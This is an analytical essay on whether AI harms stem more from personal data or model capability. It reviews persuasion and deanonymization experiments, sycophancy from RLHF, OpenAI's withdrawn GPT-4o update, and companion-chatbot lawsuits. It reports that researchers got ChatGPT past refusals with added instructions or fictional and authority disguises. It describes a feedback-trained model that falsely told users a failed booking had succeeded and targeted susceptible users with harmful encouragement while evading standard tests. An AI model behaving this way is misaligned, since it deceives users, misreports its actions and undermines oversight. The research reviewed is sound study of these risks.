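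Compulsory reporting could tilt the records in the opposite direction. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. An analyst who relied on these reports would see many incidents tied to technical capability and very little surveillance pricing. The laws don't require public disclosure of the reports, so outsiders might not be able to correct for this.

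Mengesha and colleagues propose a partial solution: estimating the trends in harm and use separately and comparing them. If harm grows faster than use, each use is becoming more dangerous. If use grows faster, safeguards may be working, even if the total number of incidents is rising. Where there is too little evidence to estimate either trend, they recommend giving no answer. Comparing trends also helps with reporting bias, since a bias that stays constant from year to year largely cancels out. Changes in media interest don't cancel out, however, and media interest in AI has changed greatly since 2022.

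### A survey of 272 experts

Incident records don't cover harms that haven't happened, so the alternative is to ask people who study them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel several times and show its members one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and its three rounds ran between September and November 2025. They covered 24 risks over the following five years.

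For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gave 10 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 25 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The score would be 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.35. These are the five highest average scores if organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks:

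| Risk | Severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Saeri and colleagues tabulate only the top five scores and show the rest on charts. Loss of privacy isn't in the top five, so it scored no more than the fifth-place score of 3.44. Surveillance has no score of its own because the list combines it with disinformation and mass influence, and that combined risk also scored no more than 3.44. The gap between first and fifth place is only 0.05, so a risk outside the table could still have scored close to the top.

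The severity score also hides large differences in harm. Substantial physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, severe harm means up to a million deaths, and catastrophic harm means more than that, yet each step counts equally in the score. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, although the second risk's expected number of deaths is thousands of times higher. The chance of catastrophic harm is therefore more informative than the score. That chance is much higher for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) than for false information (12.8%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

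One panellist's comment suggests why loss of privacy might score lower. The panellist expected frequent, substantial leaks of personal data and some severe ones, but thought that a catastrophe would require criminals to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time. Another panellist chose privacy and security as a top concern because exposed data enables other harms, such as fraud and attacks on elections. A survey that scores each risk separately can't capture this combined effect, which also appeared in the scam table.

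### How the panel and the rubric shaped the result

The top five risks only partly support the view that harm comes from capability rather than data. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, is about incentives. Centralisation of power is about who owns AI, the subject of much of Whittaker's criticism. False information covers errors that AI produces by accident, so it belongs mainly with failures. Only "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are squarely about capability, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two overlap.

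The list of 24 risks also has no category for data extraction itself. The loss of privacy category covers AI systems that leak personal data or infer private facts without consent. The combined category includes surveillance only when it is malicious and aims to manipulate politics and behaviour, which doesn't obviously include ordinary advertising. An expert who was mainly worried about companies collecting too much data, or about unpaid use of artists' work, would have had trouble recording that concern.

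Otherwise, the severity scale doesn't seem biased against privacy. In its separate privacy column, a breach affecting more than a million people counts as severe. The theft of 195 million identities in Mexico would therefore rank alongside an event that kills hundreds of thousands. Many readers would think this overrates privacy harms. The top level, catastrophic, is much harder for a privacy harm to reach. It requires a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy, while a financial loss of $100 billion also counts as catastrophic. The researchers admit that the columns may not be equivalent.

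The panel's makeup may also have affected the ranking. Of its members, 106 claimed expertise in privacy and 120 in dangerous capabilities. But experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so the ranking compares answers from different groups. If dangerous-capabilities experts are more pessimistic than privacy experts, their risk will rank higher even when the evidence is equally strong. People could also nominate themselves for the panel, which may have attracted those who worry most. In earlier forecasting studies, subject experts gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

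For one question, everyone on the panel saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, which avoided the problem of separate groups. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. The category that includes surveillance came third with 22.1%, slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. These answers are better evidence of how the whole panel compares the risks, and they support the data extraction side more than the separate groups' answers do, although some votes for the surveillance category were surely about disinformation. The panel answered before the 2026 intrusions, which may have changed some minds about dangerous capabilities.

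### What each source can measure

The three studies measure different things, and they cover only some of the four meanings of relative weight.

| | Recorded incidents | Expected harm | Counterfactual reduction | Harm a policy could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | Yes, for children | No | No | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | No | Roughly | No | Very roughly |

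Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how likely catastrophic harm would be if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce each risk. With those efforts, the estimated chance fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to about 7% for competitive dynamics. But the researchers didn't specify the measures, so each expert imagined a different set. Higher estimates also have more room to fall, and the researchers say their design can't separate this effect from experts' confidence in the remedies.

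None of the studies measures counterfactual reduction, the share of harm that removing one cause would prevent, although people usually mean this when they blame one cause. Coders can sometimes make a reasonable guess. Few of the students in Almendralejo could have made convincing fake nudes without the app, so removing the capability would probably have prevented nearly all of the harm. Removing the photographs would have been almost impossible, because classmates can take new ones. When a scam uses both leaked records and a language model, the news report shows only that the criminals had both. To find out how much each contributed, researchers have to give people messages written with and without personal data, and with and without a capable model, and compare the results.

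## Experiments that separate personal data from model capability

Nobody seems to have varied personal data and model capability separately for a whole crime like the phone-company scam. But researchers have studied two things a scammer needs to do, persuading people and finding out who they are. Personal details seem to make a capable model only slightly more persuasive, but a capable model makes data that people left online years ago much more useful for identifying them.

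### Personal details compared with better models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of the persuasion experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed them with one of 19 language models instructed to change people's minds, and rated them again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

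The researchers tested three ways of personalising a model's output, which means adapting it to data about the person receiving it. They put the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations together with participants' opinions and nine other details, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, to use all this information to choose the most persuasive of several draft replies.

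On average, personal data added 0.43 points. In the accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues give the effect without it as 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes added more:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
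| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

These gains come from different sets of models, so they can't be added together. Some also depend on the model. The reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, and larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. But a small open model with a reward model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So persuasiveness here comes largely from post-training and instructions, and a campaign doesn't need the largest model to achieve it.

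The reward model did depend on data about people, but mainly people other than the one in the conversation. It learned from 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers had measured how much each person's opinion changed. A company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations, but it seldom knows what its users thought before and after them.

These experiments also gave the models only people's opinions and demographic details, not their browsing histories, purchases or private messages. A richer profile might help more.

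Advertisers use personal data to choose whom to address as well as what to say. The experiments did not directly test choosing an audience, but their results hint at its value. Conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2. A campaign that could find its opponents and talk only to them would gain an extra 5.8 points per conversation, over ten times the gain from tailoring the words. Some of that gap exists only because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, it fits Doctorow's argument against Zuboff that data is better for finding an audience than for controlling minds.

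### A correction to the evidence for personalisation

Two months earlier, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported what looked like a much larger effect. Nine hundred people each debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

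People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal details about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such details. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from having the details.

The 81.2% and 21.9% figures both compare GPT-4 with humans, so measuring the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data (1.812 divided by 1.219 is about 1.49), with a plausible range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

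The original article called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. With the right calculation, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the data made no difference, above the usual 5% cut-off. They now say the comparison can't establish an extra advantage from personalisation.

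So the two studies disagree much less than their headline findings suggest. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates for each of their four main combinations, too few to distinguish a small gain from a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to estimate a small gain precisely.

Message length may also explain some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. If a model has room for only one argument, knowing the listener's politics could help it choose a good one. In the 2025 UK experiments, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information, so it could probably include something to suit almost anyone. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying message length and personal data together.

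Earlier studies were mixed too. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which demographic and political details gave GPT-4's messages no significant advantage. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT's messages, tailored mostly to psychological traits, changed attitudes and intended behaviour. Psychological traits may be more useful to a persuader than age or party. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that personalisation would work better in conversation than in a single message. The 2025 UK experiments used conversations, and the gain from personalisation was still under a point.

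### AI against debaters and canvassers

Many of the same researchers then tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three on political opinions, the researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

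The AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the top performers from an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of the debaters returned after coaching that included practice against the AI, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

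The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness among humans, so the AI's lead probably came from how much information it could supply. This may be why GPT-4 without personal data didn't clearly beat humans in the earlier debates, when it wrote so little at a time.

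Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. A persuader with a fast model can therefore be effective without knowing much about the listener or making accurate claims.

Participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and outside a survey, many people would ignore the message. The effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

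In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters less for a scam than for an election campaign, because scam victims need to be convinced only until they send the money.

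But these experiments don't test what the stolen file does in the phone-company scam. A customer's address and last bill make the message look as though it came from the phone company, but they don't improve the fraudster's argument. Survey volunteers have agreed to a conversation and have little reason to suspect an impostor. The finding that personal data adds little therefore applies to changing opinions and shouldn't be extended to fraud.

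### Inferring traits and names from ordinary writing

Language models can infer facts that a writer never states. Someone who complains about a particular tram line and mentions the year they left school has revealed roughly where they live and how old they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on such inferences. Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, which extracts personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts, and reported 85% to 92% accuracy. A skilled investigator could find the same clues, so the main change is that a model finds them cheaply and for many people at once.

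Lermen and colleagues tested the further step from knowing someone's traits to knowing their name. Their experiments come closest to varying capability and data separately.

To test capability, the researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then tried to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000. Each method guessed only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be correct. An older technique, adapted from an attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, identified 0.1% of the people. The best method using language models identified 45.1% from the same collection of accounts.

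One experiment tested the effect of data by keeping the model the same and varying the amount of information about each person. Researchers split the Reddit film discussions of 9,781 people into two artificial accounts each and tried to reunite the halves. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

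These results come from different sites and were measured at different levels of precision, so they can't fill in a table like the one for the scam. But they suggest that most of the risk needs both personal data and a capable model, because the older method found almost nobody even in a large store of data, and the newer one found few of the people who had left only a little data.

In another test, the researchers gave AI agents access to the web and to edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users. The agents correctly named 226 of them, at $1 to $4 per profile. About 10% of their guesses were wrong.

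### Why the test results may not carry over

Researchers can check a guess about who is behind an account only if they already know the answer, which limits whom they can test. People who publish a link between their accounts aren't trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their posts than a whistleblower would. Models may also have seen Hacker News and Reddit posts in training. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary accounts.

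The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. This test is more realistic than one that uses artificially anonymized text, but nobody has fully verified the matches.

A less obvious problem is that every person in the main Hacker News test had an account to find. In real use, many searches would have no correct answer. Let *p* be the share of people with a match, *R* the share of those whom the system identifies correctly, and *W* the share of those whom it matches to the wrong account. Let *F* be the share of people without a match for whom it makes a guess anyway. Lermen and colleagues show that

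precision = *pR* / (*pR* + *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that *R* is 45% and both *W* and *F* are 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is about 99%. If someone instead searches for 20,000 people, of whom only 200 have a match, the system correctly identifies 90 of the 200 and misidentifies one. But it also names a match for 99 people who have none, so just under half of its 190 guesses are correct. An employer or police force that trusted the 99% figure would accuse many innocent people.

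The system can make fewer false guesses by naming someone only when it is extremely confident. In a simulation with Reddit histories where only one person in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues found that it could still identify at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision, though that is much lower than the headline figure.

### Why data matters more for identification

The two groups of experiments differ because personal data plays a different role in each. A model can try to change someone's mind about immigration using facts and arguments from its training, and knowing the listener's age adds little. But it can identify someone only if that person has left traces somewhere.

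Old data can therefore become more harmful without anyone collecting more of it. Someone who wrote about an illness under a false name in 2015 could reasonably assume that nobody would spend hours tracing them, but tracing them from the same posts now takes less effort. Critics of data extraction can say that the posts should never have been available in bulk, and people who worry about capability can say that the posts were fairly safe until language models improved. As in the calculation for joint causes, each side can attribute nearly all of the harm to the cause it emphasizes.

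Forum posts are also a harder case for the data-first view than browsing histories. People publish posts for others to read, so data minimisation wouldn't remove them. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting bulk access, but they doubt that AI companies could reliably block misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

The contrast between persuasion and identification is provisional. The personalisation experiments used models from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make better use of personal details. The 2026 persuasion study compared AI with people, but did not compare AI with and without a profile.

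### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

A capable model can also help someone collect new data. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, October 2026) reports how ChatGPT responded to 110 surveillance-related requests in seven areas, including camera networks, profiles of individuals, monitoring software and disinformation. Hussain and Vincent used the public website between March and May 2026, without logging in.

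ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language. When the researchers retried the other 22 with a short added instruction meant to get around refusals, eight more succeeded. The remaining 55 requests used disguises, such as fictional stories or claims of official authority, and 40 of them succeeded. ChatGPT also sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of what the user had asked for, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

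These percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers developed their requests by trial and error, ran each one once in each form, and relied on one person to judge the answers. Two AI models that judged the same answers agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, which suggests the judgments were consistent but is little evidence about harm. Some of the requests also have lawful uses, such as checking whether a haulage company's drivers are falling asleep or unlocking a phone by matching faces.

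The study also has no comparison group. The researchers accept that much of the information is probably already online, and argue that ChatGPT's contribution is to gather it and adapt it to the user's situation. Some evidence suggests that people want this help. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned users it linked to China who had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for human rights demonstrations. But they already had the tool, so the case doesn't show that they needed AI to build it. To measure ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would have to give one group the model and another only a search engine, as the Boston trial did for laboratory work.

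## Whether commercial incentives cause harm

The experiments on persuasion and identification show what personal data and better models add, but not why a company designs a product in a certain way or releases it when it does. Both sides blame commercial incentives for those decisions. Critics of data extraction blame the profit from holding people's attention and selling advertising, while safety researchers blame the race to release more capable models before competitors do. The 272-expert panel scored that race as severely as dangerous capabilities. Evidence for one incentive isn't evidence for the other, because a monopoly could profit from attention without any race, and developers that carry no advertising can still race each other.

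### How training on approval produces sycophancy

The clearest link between engagement and harm in chatbots is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. People like agreement, and developers train models on what people like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this training turns people's preference for agreement into a fault in the model.

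In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those choices how to score answers. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores, and training makes agreement more common.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user wrongly believes antibiotics cure colds, and that the untrained model agrees in 20% of its answers. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 73% of comparisons. In the usual method, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. If *p* is the starting share of agreeing answers, *g* the gap and *β* the strength of the training, the new share is

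*p*e^(*βg*) / (*p*e^(*βg*) + 1 − *p*).

The model agrees in about 40% of its answers when the training strength *β* is 1, and in about 65% when *β* is 2. A model that was confident of the facts and agreed only 1% of the time before this training would reach only 7% with *β* at 2. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with *β* at 1 would have cut agreement from 20% to about 8%.

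Raters can also favour agreement most of the time without causing the problem. Suppose agreeing answers win 55 to 45 in nine kinds of comparison and lose 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log odds are then negative, so the reward model favours correction. A developer whose raters severely penalise dangerous agreement might therefore avoid much of the harm.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score sycophantic answers above corrective ones. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made a model's answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. An earlier study of Claude 2, *Towards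 Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), also found mixed effects. Choosing among drafts doesn't change the model itself, but reinforcement learning does, and the model Shapira and colleagues examined was more sycophantic across the full set of questions after that training than before.

They suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who shares the answer's mistake will rate it highly. They haven't tested this, but it matters commercially because a company has to pay independent raters, while its users rate answers for free.

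### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

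The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage compared well with those for the old version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. User approval had also helped to train the model, so the release test was likely to reward the same fault as the training.

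OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a real product, though OpenAI investigated itself and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report testing the ratings signal alone, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the change came from that signal. Its account also doesn't mention revenue. OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, since people return to a product they like, but an honest wish to please users would have led to the same decision.

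The quick withdrawal counts against the simplest engagement argument, that companies keep whatever holds attention. Obvious flattery embarrassed OpenAI, but a milder form that users enjoyed and journalists didn't notice would have passed the same tests and given the company much less reason to act.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains more aggressively on user ratings. They started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to play the users and give the ratings. They trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

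In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a setting resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it.

When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in their messages and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, because almost no ordinary test question contains such cues.

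Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began talking users out of the trip by remarking on the weather at their destination.

Nobody has repeated this experiment with real users, partly because doing so would be unethical. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, behaved in the same way.

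Data and capability both matter here. Paid raters reveal almost nothing about themselves, so a model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, but it can use the many details users reveal to work out whom to flatter. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, personal details helped little with wording an argument, but data was more useful for choosing the audience.

### What courts and inquiries have established about companion chatbots

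An incentive to prolong conversation seems most dangerous in companion chatbots, because they play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. They have led to many lawsuits, but as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker.

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app had drawn her son into a harmful relationship with a chatbot and lacked proper safeguards. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot just before his death and it encouraged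 him to "come home" to it. Google has said that Character.AI is a separate company whose model it had no role in designing or managing (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. These rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed, and the case ended before Garcia had to prove them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms that are not on the docket, and Garcia dropped the case permanently in October, as did families in other cases.

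The company had meanwhile stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits. Those struggles are some evidence against the idea that emotional attachment reliably makes money, though investors had valued the company at a billion dollars before the bankruptcy.

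Other allegations remain untested. Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a newly unredacted complaint that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but Character.AI had added safety measures after the conversations cited in the complaint.

On 14 October eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Prosecutors accused the company of recklessly pursuing profit (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that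 many other AI products lack, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The states also blame both data and capability. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some of the complaints ask the courts to make OpenAI delete personal information it allegedly took unlawfully from minors. Some also seek limits on self-improving AI models unless their developer can show the models are aligned with human values.

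The FTC may eventually supply better evidence about motive. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations, according to Loeb's *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*. Internal documents on those subjects would show whether anyone knowingly traded safety for attention. The orders are not accusations, and the FTC seems not to have published any findings from them.

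*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that nobody should have to prove injury, because a developer's conflict of interest with the user is itself a breach of loyalty. A developer that profits from engagement and controls a model's training, persona and memory has such a conflict, like a financial adviser who earns commission. This is a good argument for treating chatbot developers like other professionals whom people trust with private problems. But it does little to show how much harm engagement causes, because a breach of loyalty is not the same as a harm.

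### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies have pursued engagement for much longer. Their feed algorithms usually rank posts by how likely the user is to click, comment or share. Researchers have been able to replace that ranking for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest.

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some people on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that engagement ranking works as a business tool. But the change had no detectable effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but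 not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. That didn't measurably change their attitudes either.

These null results are strong evidence against the claim that a person's feed settings quickly change their politics. They are weaker evidence about engagement ranking as a whole, because everyone else in the country kept the ordinary feed, and politicians and publishers kept writing for it. Critics later pointed out that Meta also took emergency measures around the election, which changed the ordinary feed during the experiment.

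Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts that attacked political opponents, and users said those posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts it chose. This is direct evidence that the posts people engage with can differ from the posts they want to see.

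*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. Showing people fewer of these posts made them feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them feel colder. The experiment changed only how many hostile posts people saw and left the rest of the feed mostly unchanged, which may be why it found an effect when a test of Meta's chronological feed did not.

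A seven-week experiment run in 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026), suggests another reason for the earlier null results. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. People who switched the other way didn't move towards less conservative ones, apparently because they kept following accounts they had added while using the algorithmic feed. Removing an algorithm after years of use may therefore reveal little about the effect it had at the start. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

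The effects in these studies are small and concern political attitudes, whereas the families suing chatbot companies describe isolation and self-harm. Few of the experiments isolate the profit motive. X's algorithm, for example, promoted conservative content, which a company might do for reasons other than engagement.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below the answers for people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Advertising income reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. It also puts ChatGPT's audience at more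 than 1.2 billion people a week.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses advertisements by using the current conversation to predict which will be relevant and get results, and by taking advertisers' bids into account. If a user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, facts stored in ChatGPT's memory, and the user's responses to earlier advertisements. This fits the surveillance business model that Zuboff describes.

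OpenAI has set limits that search and social media companies often did not. It says advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, never users' chats, and can't influence answers. It doesn't show advertisements beside conversations about health, mental health or politics, or in accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Users can turn personalisation off, and people on the Free plan can remove advertisements by accepting fewer messages and features. Personalised advertisements weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

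These are the company's promises, and outsiders can check only some of them. The important one for sycophancy is that OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent. But advertisements appear below answers, so longer conversations create more space to sell. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and more tools for measuring whether advertisements work. OpenAI now has to resist a financial incentive to prolong conversations that it didn't have when its only consumer income came from subscriptions.

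There is no good evidence yet that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. The timing also counts against blaming advertising for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI withdrew it more than nine months before showing its first advertisement. The incentives to sell subscriptions, grow and please users were enough to cause sycophancy without advertising. Advertising could make sycophancy worse, and a fair test would compare the answers that free and paying users get to the same questions over the next few years.

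### The race between developers

Safety researchers worry about how companies behave towards their rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers would each earn $10 billion if both delayed their models for safety testing, and $6 billion if neither did, because accidents would drive customers away. If only one delays, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. Each developer earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so even if neither is reckless or mistaken, both release early and earn $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

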